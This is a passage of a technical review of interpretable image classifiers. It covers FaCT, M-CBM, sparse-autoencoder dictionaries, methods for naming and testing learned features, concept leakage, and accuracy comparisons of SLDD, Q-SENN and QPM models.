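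$$|\cos(w, x)|^{B-1}\; w^\top x$$

where $\cos(w,x)$ measures how well the input $x$ lines up with the weights. Take $B = 2$, weights of (1, 0) and an input of (3, 4). The product $w^\top x$ is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. For this input, the unit behaves exactly like a linear one with weights of (0.6, 0). A series of such layers likewise behaves like a single matrix, although a different input gives a different matrix. The logit is then

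$$y_c = \sum_k \sum_p \tilde w_{ckp}(U)\, U_{kp}$$

where $U_{kp}$ is the activation of entry $k$ in cell $p$ of the image grid and $\tilde w$ are the weights for this image. The inner sum is the entry's contribution. The same reasoning works backwards from an entry to the pixels, provided that the encoder has no bias either, since a bias would add an amount that belongs to no pixel. In one example, a "yellow" entry in an early layer supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus", and an early "curve" entry supplies 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" entry.

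Like SENN, FaCT has weights that change with the input, but it computes them from the dictionary activations alone. Two photographs with the same activations in the same places therefore get the same weights and logits.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues froze B-cos networks already trained on ImageNet and trained only the autoencoders. They trained each autoencoder on activation vectors sampled at individual grid cells, with more samples from cells that mattered for the prediction. The dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 entries, and inserting them reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points.

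The Top-K rule usually kept 16 or 32 entries for each grid cell separately. The last block of a ResNet50 normally has 49 cells, so $K = 16$ allows up to 784 different entries for one photograph. Most of a logit comes from far fewer entries, but an image can still have many more than five active features.

### How consistent and understandable FaCT's entries are

An entry is consistent if it responds to the same kind of thing in different photographs. Human annotations of object parts are a poor test of this, because they have no label for a ship's mast or the white stripe on a dog's face. FaCT therefore introduces the C²-score, which uses features from DINOv2. It averages these features over the pixels that activated the entry in each photograph, then computes the cosine similarity between the averages for all pairs of photographs, giving strong activations more weight. Finally, it subtracts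 the result for a "concept" with random heat maps.

Without the subtraction, any method with a separate dictionary for each class would look consistent, because random heat maps score 0.40 within a single class but almost zero across all of ImageNet.

FaCT's entries scored 0.37 on average in the last block of a ResNet50, compared with 0.09 for the original B-cos features. Some of this gain may reflect the size of the dictionary, since 16,384 entries can each be more specific than 2,048 features. The score also covers only the top 5% of photographs that activate an entry, so it does not show what weaker activations mean.

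In one study, 38 volunteers rated entries from 1 to 5 for interpretability after seeing the ten photographs that most activated each one. They found FaCT's entries much easier to interpret than the original features, though some entries still got low ratings. Every participant's ratings correlated positively with the C²-score.

People rated early-layer entries about half a point higher with heat maps. But the published comparison covers entries that had averaged 2.5 or less without the maps, and only about four people rated each version. Some of those low averages were probably due to chance, so a second group would probably have rated those entries higher even without the maps. The study asked people whether they saw a pattern, not whether they could predict the network's decisions.

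The researchers tested the contribution scores by removing entries from the most to the least important and recording how fast the logit fell. It fell faster when they ranked entries by contribution than when they used two standard importance measures, saliency and Sobol indices. The Sobol method was at a disadvantage because the dictionary was so large. The researchers could run only four of the 32 sampling designs that an earlier method used, and even these required over 32,000 runs of the network per image.

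In early layers, deleting a few entries made accuracy collapse. These entries were active in every photograph, probably because an autoencoder without biases has to use some entries to represent the average activation. They can supply a large part of a logit without carrying information specific to the photograph. When the researchers exempted them from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, but ranking by contribution still worked best.

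A shared dictionary also helps explain errors. When FaCT classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, entries for balls, jerseys, limbs and people in sports shirts contributed to both classes. CRAFT, a method with separate concepts for each class, found a "floor" concept for basketball and another for volleyball but did not indicate that they were related. However, FaCT's figures for this example are shares of each class's positive contributions. To see which entries decided the outcome, a reader would need the contributions themselves, so that they could subtract one class's from the other's.

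Retraining may produce a partly different dictionary. In FaCT, dictionaries trained with different values of $K$ but otherwise the same settings had similarity scores of 0.76 for an early block and 0.70 for a late one, where 1 means identical.

### Naming the entries and predicting through them

The mechanistic concept bottleneck model (M-CBM) uses a sparse autoencoder only to discover concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* argues that an entry's name is a hypothesis about what the entry detects, so a model that predicts through the raw entries could mislead people who trust the names. M-CBM therefore learns the named concepts anew instead of using the raw entries to predict.

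The procedure starts by training a sparse autoencoder on the feature vectors of a trained classifier and removing dictionary entries that hardly affect the classifier's predictions. GPT-4.1, a model that accepts text and pictures, then names each remaining entry. It receives ten photographs that activate the entry, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not, half of them chosen to look similar to the first ten. The instructions forbid class names. A further step merges entries whose names mean almost the same thing.

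Next, GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 photographs, half of which activated the original entry. The model receives the photographs in grids of 25, along with a reference grid of strongly activating examples. A new linear layer learns to predict these labels from the frozen classifier's features, and a sparse decision layer predicts the class from the resulting concept scores.

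| | CUB-2011 | ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Dictionary entries | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Active entries per image, on average | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |
| Named concepts in the finished model | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Concept prediction (AUC) | 90.0% | 80.6% | 88.9% |

The new layer gives every concept a score for every image, so the scores are not sparse, even though the codes are. Explanations are short because most weights in the decision layer are zero. If both the score and the weight are negative, the concept's absence supports the class, and the explanation lists the concept with "NOT" in front.

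For one photograph of the ImageNet class "bridegroom", the largest contributions came from a bride in a white dress holding a bouquet (4.07), a group of people in formal clothes (2.06), a man's suit jacket with shirt and tie (1.62) and the upper part of a wedding dress (1.27). A fifth concept added 0.46, and the other 2,643 together added 0.26. The explanation is easy to read, but more than half of the score for "bridegroom" came from the two concepts that describe the bride, both of which include her dress. The 0.26 is a net total, so larger positive and negative contributions may have cancelled out.

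The last row of the table gives the probability that the model scores a random image with a concept above a random image without it, averaged over concepts. Guessing would give 50%. The figures are high, but the labels in this test also came from GPT-4.1, so the figures show that the model learned to apply concepts as GPT-4.1 does. In a separate check on CUB-2011's attributes, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human annotators in 69.5% of cases, or 74.0% when it was given one photograph at a time. GPT-4.1's errors don't account for all the disagreement, because a single non-expert provided each human label and many of those labels are wrong.

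The choice of labelling model has a large effect. InternVL3.5, an open-source alternative, gave entries vaguer and more similar names, so more of them merged. The ImageNet model then had 1,768 concepts, its AUC fell to 71.0%, and its accuracy with short explanations fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. Unlike FaCT's entries, M-CBM's concepts have not yet been tested with human readers, so the evidence that people understand them is limited to plausible names and examples.

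### One entry or several

An explanation used two lines for the bride's dress, which raises the question of when a single entry can represent a whole concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask whether an entry is active for exactly those examples.

An entry with a ReLU encoder is active on one side of a flat boundary. Let $C$ be the examples of a concept, $D$ all the other examples, and $\operatorname{Conv}$ the convex hull, the smallest region that contains a set and all straight lines between its points. One entry can separate the concept if and only if

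$$\operatorname{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\operatorname{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

where the bar adds the region's edge. If other examples surround the concept on all sides, no single boundary will do, but several entries that are active together can enclose it. This works if and only if $\operatorname{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$, meaning that no other example lies within the concept's hull or arbitrarily close to it.

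The pineapples may not meet even this weaker condition. If photographs of other fruit lie between the peeled pineapples and those in the field, any region that encloses both groups also contains the other fruit. A linear decision layer can still recognize the class by giving a positive weight to one entry for each group, so that each photograph needs only one of these entries.

Zhang and colleagues tested the geometry on artificial data and on DINOv3's representations of ten ImageNet classes, using the F1 score to measure how well dictionary entries matched a concept. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU entry scored 0.405 and seven entries together scored 0.887. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the score rose from 0.446 with one entry to 0.768 with five. They had chosen tench because a linear classifier can separate it easily, so one well-placed boundary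 should have come close to matching it, but the dictionary had not learned that boundary.

Top-K dictionaries behave differently from ReLU dictionaries because their entries compete. An entry switches off wherever enough others score higher, which gives it extra boundaries. Over ten image classes and five categories of restaurant and business reviews, 13 of the 15 concepts reached their best ReLU score with several entries, but for 12 of the 15, the best score across both kinds of dictionary came from a single Top-K entry. Because of this competition, an inactive entry in a Top-K model such as FaCT does not prove that its pattern is absent from the photograph.

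### Small pools and large dictionaries

At one minute per feature, a person can review a QPM's pool of 50 features in 50 minutes, M-CBM's 2,648 ImageNet concepts in 44 hours, and a FaCT dictionary of 16,384 entries in 273 hours. Naming the features automatically shortens the work, but the reader then relies on the model that produced the names.

Keeping each explanation short does not greatly reduce the total number of concepts a model uses. On ImageNet, M-CBM's decision layer still used 2,572 concepts when about five were enough to cover 95% of a class's score for an average image. M-CBM uses the same weights for all images, so a reader can look up which concepts matter for a class. For example, "modem" and "radio" share concepts for ports and antennas, but indicator lights count toward "modem" and control knobs toward "radio". With FaCT, a reader can only collect concept contributions from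 many photographs, and these may not be typical.

Some evidence suggests that varied classes benefit from a larger vocabulary. The M-CBM paper compared a limit of five weights per class with a limit of about five important concepts per image. For the seven kinds of skin lesion, the limit per image let the model use 47 concepts instead of 29 and raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.8%. The gain was only about one point for birds and ImageNet. The larger vocabulary may not account for the whole difference, because the limit per image is looser: it ignores the last 5% of the contributions.

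A small pool forces classes to share features, which discourages features that detect a single class but can give one feature several unrelated meanings. A large dictionary doesn't force this sharing. FaCT learned an entry for fox heads that only two classes use, and one for animal eyes that many species share. This mix of rare and common features is closer to how people describe animals. But a rare entry may have a fault that nobody finds until an unusual photograph activates it.

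### Searching a dictionary for scanner effects

When a dictionary is too large to inspect by hand, a second classifier can search it for a particular kind of fault. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts from tissue images whether prostate cancer will return within five years of surgery. Such models often perform worse when a hospital uses a different scanner or prepares the tissue differently.

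Witte and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 entries on the output of H0-mini, a pathology model that represents each patch of tissue by 768 numbers. They averaged the codes over all patches to get one vector per tissue sample. Using 8,141 samples scanned on two scanners, they trained a linear classifier to tell which scanner had produced an image, and used its weights to rank the entries by how strongly they indicated the second scanner. They then set the top entries to zero and trained a linear classifier to predict relapse from the rest, using only images from the first scanner.

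The table shows the AUC for predicting relapse. The last two columns are for dictionaries with the top 256 or 3,500 scanner entries removed.

| Test images | Original 768 values | All 3,840 entries | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two scanners | 68.4% | 69.3% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| Four unfamiliar procedures, average | 61.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| The "thin" procedure alone | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 58.6% |

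The gains are small, and for the procedure labelled "thin" every version of the dictionary did worse than the original values. More surprisingly, the model's performance fell little when it kept only 340 entries. The choice of entries does matter, because removing many of those typical of the first scanner lowered performance substantially.

Pictures of the most active tissue suggest that some scanner entries respond to the slide background, while the relapse entries mostly respond to coherent tissue structures. Witte and colleagues have not yet narrowed the relapse entries to a set small enough for pathologists to examine.

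## What a learned feature stands for

To find out what one of those relapse entries detects, a pathologist would have to look at the tissue that activates it. Similarly, people have to infer the meaning of any other feature learned without labels from the inputs that activate it.

### Where and when a feature responds

A heat map for a single feature shows where in a picture the feature responds. Norrenbrock and colleagues make theirs by blurring the picture one square at a time. Let $f(I)$ be the feature's activation on the original picture and $f(I_{pxy})$ its activation after they blur the square of side $p$ at position $(x,y)$. The map's value at that position is

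$$L_p(x,y) = \max\big(0,\; f(I) - f(I_{pxy})\big)$$

Suppose a feature's activation is 3.0. If blurring the wing lowers it to 1.2, the wing gets a value of 1.8. If blurring a branch raises it to 3.1, the branch gets zero, because blur should not add a feature to a picture. The researchers repeat this with squares from 28 to 224 pixels wide, divide the map for each size by its highest value, and add the maps together.

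ExcitationBP, the method behind the XNN's heat maps, passes an activation back through the layers. Blurring is more direct because it measures how the feature responds when the picture changes, but it can mislead. A plain yellow belly is still yellow after blurring, so a feature that detects the colour may hardly respond. Each map is also divided by its own maximum, so a square size that barely affected the feature counts as much as one that affected it strongly.

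A heat map explains one activation in one picture. To find a meaning that holds across pictures, people sort the pictures by activation and look for what changes as the activation changes. Norrenbrock and colleagues did this with a network that recognises 100 types of aircraft. One feature seemed to be either on or off, and the pictures and heat maps suggested that it detected aircraft with four engines. To test this, they looked only at two four-engine types, the A340-500 and the BAE 146-300. The four engines were not clearly visible in the photographs of these types that had the lowest activations.

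Staying within the two types was a sensible precaution, because aircraft with four engines differ from those with two in many other ways. But a photograph that hides an engine often shows the aircraft from an unusual angle or cuts part of it off, which could also weaken a feature that stands for the whole aircraft. The researchers mention that the feature may instead respond to propellers. Both ideas could be correct, since a feature can have several meanings, and the researchers say that how thorough the analysis has to be depends on the application.

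### Comparing activations with annotated attributes

Where annotators have recorded attributes, as in CUB-2011, a researcher can compare a feature's average activation with and without each one. For attribute $a$ and feature $j$, Norrenbrock and colleagues compute

$$C_{aj} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i \in a^+} f_{ij} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \in a^-} f_{ij}}{\max_i f_{ij} - \min_i f_{ij}}$$

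where $a^+$ is the set of training photographs with the attribute and $a^-$ the set without it. They leave out photographs for which the annotator was only guessing. If a feature averages 2.0 on birds with a red wing and 0.5 on the others, and its activations range from −1 to 4, its score for "red wing" is 1.5 divided by 5, or 30%.

In the example model, some features matched colours, others matched shapes such as a needle-like bill, and some matched no particular attribute. The decision layer gave the needle-bill feature a non-zero weight for all four species that show such a bill in more than 30% of their photographs. This supports calling it a needle-bill feature, because such a feature should help to recognise these species.

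*Q-SENN* uses the same difference but divides it by the feature's average value minus its minimum. It takes the best-matching attribute for each feature and averages over the features. On CUB-2011, the result was 1.0 for the dense baseline, 1.9 for the SLDD-Model and 2.2 for Q-SENN. A concept bottleneck model trained on some of the same attributes reached 3.0.

The new denominator has an unwelcome effect. Suppose a dataset has 30 photographs of each of 200 species, and ten of the species, including the goldfinch, have a yellow breast. One feature has an activation of 5 on every yellow-breasted bird and 0 on all others. Another has an activation of 5 on goldfinches only.

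| | Yellow-breast feature | Goldfinch detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average with a yellow breast | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average without one | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all photographs | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Difference divided by range | 100% | 10% |
| Difference divided by average | 20 | 20 |

The original score clearly separates the two features, but the version in *Q-SENN* gives both a score of 20. A high *Q-SENN* score therefore does not show that a feature is general, and readers also need something like the dependence measure. The original score fails in a narrower case. If goldfinches were the only birds with yellow breasts, the goldfinch detector would also get 100%.

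Both versions measure only whether the feature and the attribute occur together. When the same species have yellow breasts and black wings, a feature that detects one of these properties scores well for both.

### Matching features to text with CLIP

Most datasets have no attribute labels. *Q-SENN* therefore proposes a method that needs only a list of possible names and CLIP, which maps pictures and texts to vectors that are similar if the text fits the picture. Each name becomes a short caption, such as "This is a photo of a red wing of a bird". CLIP then gives a similarity $s_{ia}$ for every training photograph $i$ and caption $a$. The score of caption $a$ for feature $j$ is

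$$A_{ja} = \sum_i v_{ij}\, s_{ia}, \qquad v_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}(f_j)}{\operatorname{std}(f_j)}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the standardised activation, which is positive for photographs that activate the feature more than average and negative for the rest.

If four photographs have activations of 4, 4, 0 and 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, so the values of $v$ are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If their similarities to "red wing" are 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, that caption scores 0.16. A caption such as "a bird", with a similarity of 0.35 to all four, scores zero because it fits every picture equally well. The method therefore favours captions that fit better as the activation rises.

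To test the method, the researchers ranked CUB-2011's 312 attributes for each feature by how much the feature's average activation rose when the attribute was present, then found the rank of CLIP's choice. The average rank was 43.1, compared with 156.5 for a random choice and 122.9 for the best fixed list that ignores which feature is being named. CLIP's choice is much better than chance, but for a typical feature, dozens of other attributes fit the activations better.

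CLIP did better when the comparison covered only one type of attribute, such as wing colours, with an average position of 2.7 compared with 7.3 for a random choice. CLIP seems to be better at choosing a colour for the wing than at recognising that the feature concerns the wing. Names with higher scores were also more accurate. For the three quarters of features with the highest scores, the median position within the type was 1.

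The remaining quarter of the features are best left unnamed, because *Q-SENN* suggests that they may detect something CUB-2011's annotators did not record. In that case, even the best caption on the list would be wrong.

The test does not fully confirm the other names either, because its reference ranking also depends on which attributes and activations occur together. If the same species have yellow breasts and black wings, the ranking and CLIP can both match the feature to the breast when it actually detects the wings. This is a good reason to treat a name as a hypothesis, as *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* does.

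### Letting people group the activations

Attribute scores and CLIP are limited to names that someone has already listed, but Hamidi-Haines and colleagues let people invent their own. For twelve bird species, they collected 1,502 heat maps of the x-features that supplied most of the evidence in each photograph. They did not sort the maps by x-feature beforehand. Five annotators sorted the maps of each species into groups that seemed to show the same thing and named the groups. The annotators could merge groups, move maps between them and leave out any map they could not interpret.

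For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. Some highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear piece of background. Others made sense but had too few similar maps to form a group. Most photographs had at least one named map, but most annotators named every map in fewer than half of the photographs. According to Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, one x-feature usually dominates the decision, and the weaker ones tend to produce maps that are hard to recognise.

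The annotators largely agreed on which maps deserved a name. Most often all five named a map, and the next most common result was that none did. On average, two annotators both named 79% of the maps that at least one of them had named.

The researchers matched each group made by one annotator with at most one made by the other, covering as many shared maps as possible. The matched groups covered 78% of the maps that both annotators had named. Together, the two figures mean that roughly 62% of the maps that either annotator named ended up in matched groups. When one group could match several, coverage of the maps both had named rose from 78% to 91%. For example, one annotator's "wing" corresponded to another's "open wing" and "body".

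People agreed less on the names. In the matched groups, the two names meant the same thing for 57% of the maps. The figure was 98% when one name only had to include the other, as "wing and eye" includes "wing". That standard is generous, because an explanation that cites the wing differs from one that cites the wing and the eye.

Some of the agreement may also come from species that gave annotators little choice. Under one annotator's names, 88% of the explanations for the black-capped vireo consisted of the single word "eye". When one group is that large, two people's groups will overlap heavily even if they had different things in mind. The name "eye" is also uncertain, because this bird has bold white markings around its eye, and a heat map centred there does not show whether the network responds to the eye or to the markings.

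### One feature for several concepts

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also measured how consistently each x-feature matched a single concept, by calculating the share of named maps that belonged to the x-feature's most common concept. The share would be 100% if every x-feature had exactly one meaning. Averaged over the five annotators, it was 77% for the red-winged blackbird, 41% for the Laysan albatross and 37% for the common tern, so giving each of the tern's x-features a single fixed name would be wrong more often than right.

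Concepts were less often spread over several x-features. The share of a concept's maps that came from its main x-feature ranged from 59% for the common tern to 90% for the northern fulmar. The fulmar's share was high partly because most of its photographs had only one important x-feature.

The annotators' choices caused some of the splitting. One annotator separated the albatross's open wing from its closed wing, so a feature that consistently detected wings would count as covering two concepts. This mismatch does little harm, because "wing" would be an accurate name for both.

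One of the downy woodpecker's x-features is harder to name, because no ordinary word covers everything it marks. Qi and colleagues found that it marks the red spot on males and stripes on females, which have no red spot. Someone who saw only a few photographs of males would call the feature "red spot". Comparing them with other species would seem to confirm the name, because most of those species lack the spot and do not activate the feature. The mistake shows only when one compares male and female downy woodpeckers, because the feature is active on females without any red.

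Both markings help identify a downy woodpecker, and nothing in the XNN's training requires it to separate them.

### Information that the name leaves out

A feature's name may be correct but incomplete. Researchers call it leakage when a feature carries information about the class that its name does not cover.

Suppose that species A and B both have black caps, and that a network separates them with a single feature called "black cap", scored from 0 to 1. A's cap is glossier, and the feature happens to score 0.9 for a typical A and 0.7 for a typical B. The decision layer computes A's lead over B as

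$$y_A - y_B = 10f - 8$$

| | Score for "black cap" | Lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical A | 0.9 | +1 |
| Typical B | 0.7 | −1 |
| Either bird, after an expert sets the score to 1 | 1 | +2 |

The network classifies both birds correctly, but its explanation is misleading. It suggests that B lost points for lacking a proper black cap, when the network was using the gloss. One advantage of named concepts is that an expert can correct them, but in the last row, an expert who confirms that B has a black cap makes the network choose A.

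Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, whose features have names from the start. According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) suggested that models which learn concepts and classes together store additional information alongside the concepts. *ELUDE* (2022) came to a similar conclusion. Joint training makes this likely because the classification loss also adjusts the concept scores. In the example, the loss would fall if the network moved the scores 0.9 and 0.7 further apart, although the correct label for the cap is "present" in both cases.

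Learning the concepts first and the classes afterwards removes this incentive, but the concept scores may still contain class patterns by accident, and the final layer can learn to use them. The M-CBM paper describes leakage as a known problem of all concept bottleneck models. Researchers can measure it when the concepts are annotated, but measurement is much harder for models that generate their own concepts, because those concepts have no labels.

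The labels can even cause leakage. VLG-CBM, a model from 2024, gets a list of concepts from a language model and uses an object detector to mark them in photographs. According to the M-CBM paper, this still causes leakage because the annotations depend on the class. For example, if the detector checks for a yellow breast only in species for which the language model listed one, a yellow-breasted bird of any other species is labeled as not having one. To reproduce these labels, the concept layer has to learn something about the species.

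The features of an XNN or a QPM have no names during training, so the networks cannot store information beyond what the names describe. A mismatch between a feature's name and what it detects arises once someone names the feature and a reader assumes the name describes everything it detects.

### Why random words can work

According to the M-CBM paper, Yan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a concept bottleneck model can reach similar accuracy when random words replace its concepts. This result is unsurprising if the classification doesn't depend on what the words mean.

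Suppose a concept's score is the product of a picture's vector $f$ and a vector $t_k$ for the word, as in a simple model based on CLIP. The decision layer then multiplies each score by a weight $v_k$:

$$y = \sum_k v_k\,(t_k^\top f) = \Big(\sum_k v_k\, t_k\Big)^{\!\top} f$$

The sum in brackets is a single vector of weights for the original picture vector. If the words' vectors point in enough different directions, training can combine them into any set of weights.

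A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose that the first entry of $f$ alone identifies goldfinches, that the vector for "umbrella" is (1, 1), and that the vector for "Thursday" is (1, −1). Half the umbrella score plus half the Thursday score equals the first entry. A goldfinch photograph with $f = (3, 1)$ scores 4 for "umbrella" and 2 for "Thursday", so its logit is $2 + 1 = 3$, the same as a classifier using only the first entry would give. The explanation would attribute the classification mostly to "umbrella" and partly to "Thursday", though neither has anything to do with goldfinches.

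If the picture vectors have 512 dimensions, a model that uses 512 words with linearly independent vectors can reproduce every linear classifier on the original vectors. Randomly chosen words will normally be linearly independent in this way. The accuracy of a model with many concepts therefore mainly reflects the quality of the underlying picture vectors. A smaller set of words loses some information but may keep most of what a particular task needs.

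When people name features after training, the network's accuracy is not evidence that the names are right. Swapping the names "golden feather" and "red forehead" in the goldfinch explanation would make the explanation wrong without changing any logits.

### When people and networks disagree about similarity

Prototype networks, such as ProtoPNet, explain a decision by showing a part of the image and a learned example that it resembles. The explanation works only if the reader also sees the resemblance. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite two studies, *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) and *HIVE* (Kim et al., 2022), that indicate a gap between the similarities people perceive and those the networks compute.

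This result does not apply directly to an XNN or a QPM, because their explanations don't include a claim that two pictures look alike. It also doesn't affect their calculations, since a feature contributes the same amount whatever people see in the picture. But people often name a feature by looking for what the photographs that activate it most have in common, and they assume that the network responded to the same similarity they see. If this assumption fails for prototypes, it may well fail for these features too.

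Ordinary features have one advantage over prototypes. Prototypes encourage readers to judge from one or two examples, whereas a person naming a feature can look at hundreds of photographs, including those with middling and low activations, and can compare the name with annotations. People may still all settle on the same wrong name. The agreement in the study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues shows that five people saw similar things in the maps, but it cannot show that the network was responding to those things. The gull study, in which the XNN's heat maps helped people sort pictures, has the same limitation. *Q-SENN* acknowledges that its scores cannot replace experiments with people.

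### Sparser layers and shared features

Letting each decision use fewer features can limit leakage. The random-word trick needs many words, because a few random directions are unlikely to add up to the one that identifies goldfinches. In 512 dimensions, five random directions can reproduce on average only 5/512, or about 1%, of the goldfinch direction's squared length. Picking the best five from thousands of random words will do better, but with so few features, meaningful concepts should have a clear advantage. The M-CBM paper therefore compares models only when their explanations are about equally short.

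Sparsity cannot prevent every leak. The black-cap example uses only one feature, but differences between that feature's scores carry the extra information. A short explanation does make such a leak easier to investigate, because there are fewer feature names to check.

When classes share a feature with equal weights, small differences in its activation cannot separate them, so training is less likely to create those differences. *Q-SENN* offers some evidence for this. It counts a feature as binary if a clustering algorithm finds exactly two clusters in the feature's activations. On CUB-2011, 80.4% of Q-SENN's features were binary, compared with 53.2% when the weights were unequal and 15% in the dense baseline. The concept bottleneck model reached 67%, although its training labels were binary.

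A feature can also be binary because it detects a single class. To check for this, the researchers counted the photographs in the higher cluster. For every binary feature of Q-SENN, that cluster held more photographs than the largest class, so the feature must respond to several species. Across five training runs, only one feature of the dense baseline met this condition.

These results make it more plausible that Q-SENN's features correspond to properties that a bird either has or lacks. They do not show which properties these are, and scores of 0.9 and 0.7 could still fall into the same cluster.

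### Testing a name by changing the picture

The most direct way to test a feature's name is to change the named property in the picture and leave everything else the same. Setting the feature to zero doesn't test the name, because it only removes the feature's contribution from the sum.

Suppose someone has named the woodpecker feature "red spot" and measures these activations:

| Photograph | Activation |
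|---|---|
| Male | 4.0 |
| Same male, red spot painted over | 3.7 |
| Female | 3.9 |
| Same female, stripes painted over | 1.1 |
| Bird of another species, red spot added | 0.3 |

Painting over the male's red spot changed the activation only slightly, and adding a spot to another bird did not raise it, which is evidence against the feature being a detector of red spots. Painting over the female's stripes lowered the activation, so the feature depends on the stripes at least in females. The small change in the male suggests that his stripes may be enough to activate it too, even though the heat map was brightest on the red. Testing a photograph of the male with both markings painted over would help settle this.

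Wong and colleagues applied the same principle by adding fences and water to photographs, but they recorded the predicted class, which also depends on other features. Testing a feature's name requires recording the activation of that feature. Norrenbrock did record activations when blurring squares, but the results, like other heat maps, show only which region matters.

Edited pictures can also mislead. A badly painted patch may introduce an edge or texture absent from the training images, and this may change the activation. One useful control is to paint over a patch of the same size elsewhere on the bird. Testing one name properly takes several edits on many photographs, so testing every name is realistic only for a small pool of features.

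## How much accuracy a small set of features costs

A person can test every feature in a small pool, but a small pool also gives the network less to classify with. A network that imitates another, such as the XNN, doesn't always match the original's decisions. On photographs of rooms, it differed on about one in twenty. Networks that make the prediction themselves, such as the SLDD-Model, Q-SENN and QPM, lose accuracy instead.

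A network can lose little accuracy and still classify many images differently from the original. On CUB-2011, *Q-SENN* reports 86.7% accuracy for the dense baseline and 85.9% for Q-SENN. The two networks may disagree on only 0.8% of the photographs if Q-SENN repeats all the baseline's mistakes and adds a few, but they disagree on 27.4% if they never fail on the same photograph. The paper's term "fidelity" can mislead here because the paper measures it by accuracy, not by agreement with another network.

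### The same model under different protocols

Accuracy figures are comparable only within one experimental set-up. Norrenbrock and colleagues first reported 84.0% for the SLDD-Model on CUB-2011, 2.6 points below their dense baseline. In *Q-SENN*, the same design reached 85.7%, 1.0 point below the dense baseline. Both papers used pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, but the later experiments distorted the training pictures in more ways. This probably helped the sparse model, while the dense baseline gained only 0.1 points.

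These are the results from *Q-SENN* for a ResNet50. The glm-saga row is an ordinary network with a refitted sparse layer and no fine-tuning.

| Model | Features in the pool | Features per class | CUB-2011 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense baseline | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.7% | 76.1% |
| glm-saga | 2,048 | up to 5 on average | 77.7% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 on average | 85.7% | 72.7% |
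| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 on average | 85.9% | 74.3% |

The SLDD-Model and Q-SENN differ in accuracy on the birds by about a dozen of the 5,774 test photographs, and Q-SENN's accuracy varied by 0.4 points between training runs. The 1.6-point lead on ImageNet is more substantial.

PyTorch has newer ResNet50 weights that are more accurate than the ImageNet baseline, reaching about 81%, but the researchers avoided them because of their class detectors. Someone who would otherwise use the newer weights therefore loses between six and seven percentage points of accuracy, rather than the two lost relative to the baseline.

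*QPM* uses smaller pictures (224 by 224 pixels) and crops the bird photographs to the bird. For glm-saga and PIP-Net, the second column counts the features the finished model uses. ProtoPool is a prototype network whose classes share prototypes.

| Model | Features in total | Features per class | CUB-2011 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense baseline | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 76.1% |
| glm-saga | 809 (birds), 1,627 (ImageNet) | 5 | 78.0% | 58.0% |
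| PIP-Net | 731 | 12 | 82.0% | – |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 79.4% | – |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 84.5% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 74.2% |

Q-SENN loses 1.9 points on the birds here, compared with 0.8 in the other set-up. ProtoPool's accuracy varies even more. *Q-SENN* reports 85.5% for ProtoPool on the same kind of cropped pictures. For *QPM*, the researchers started every model from ImageNet training alone, which lowered ProtoPool's accuracy. They also report that they could not reproduce its published results even when they first trained it on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs.

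*DINO-QPM* does not crop the bird photographs. It has no ImageNet results, so the last column shows Stanford Cars, a dataset covering 196 car models. The first two rows and the last four use the frozen DINOv2 model.

| Model | Features in the pool | Features per class | CUB-2011 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the summary vector | 768 | 768 | 87.9% | 91.7% |
| Dense layer on averaged patch features | 512 | 512 | 78.1% | 92.9% |
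| Dense ResNet50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet50 QPM | 50 | 5 | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| DINO-SLDD | 50 | 5 | 84.6% | 92.9% |
| DINO-QSENN | 50 | 5 | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| DINO-QPM | 50 | 5 | 88.3% | 94.0% |
| DINO-QPM Compact | 40 | 4 | 88.3% | 94.0% |

All three tables come from one research group in Hannover, which also designed the SLDD-Model, Q-SENN, QPM and DINO-QPM. The group publishes its code, but outside replications would make the small differences more credible.

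### The small pool costs more than the short lists

The loss could come from allowing only five features per class or from keeping only 50 features overall. Norrenbrock and colleagues also trained models with only the five-feature limit. The table shows their results for a ResNet50. FGVC-Aircraft contains images of different aircraft types, and NABirds contains images of North American birds.

| Dataset | Classes | Dense baseline | Five per class, pool of 2,048 | Five per class, pool of 50 |
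|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 91.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 93.6% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| CUB-2011 | 200 | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
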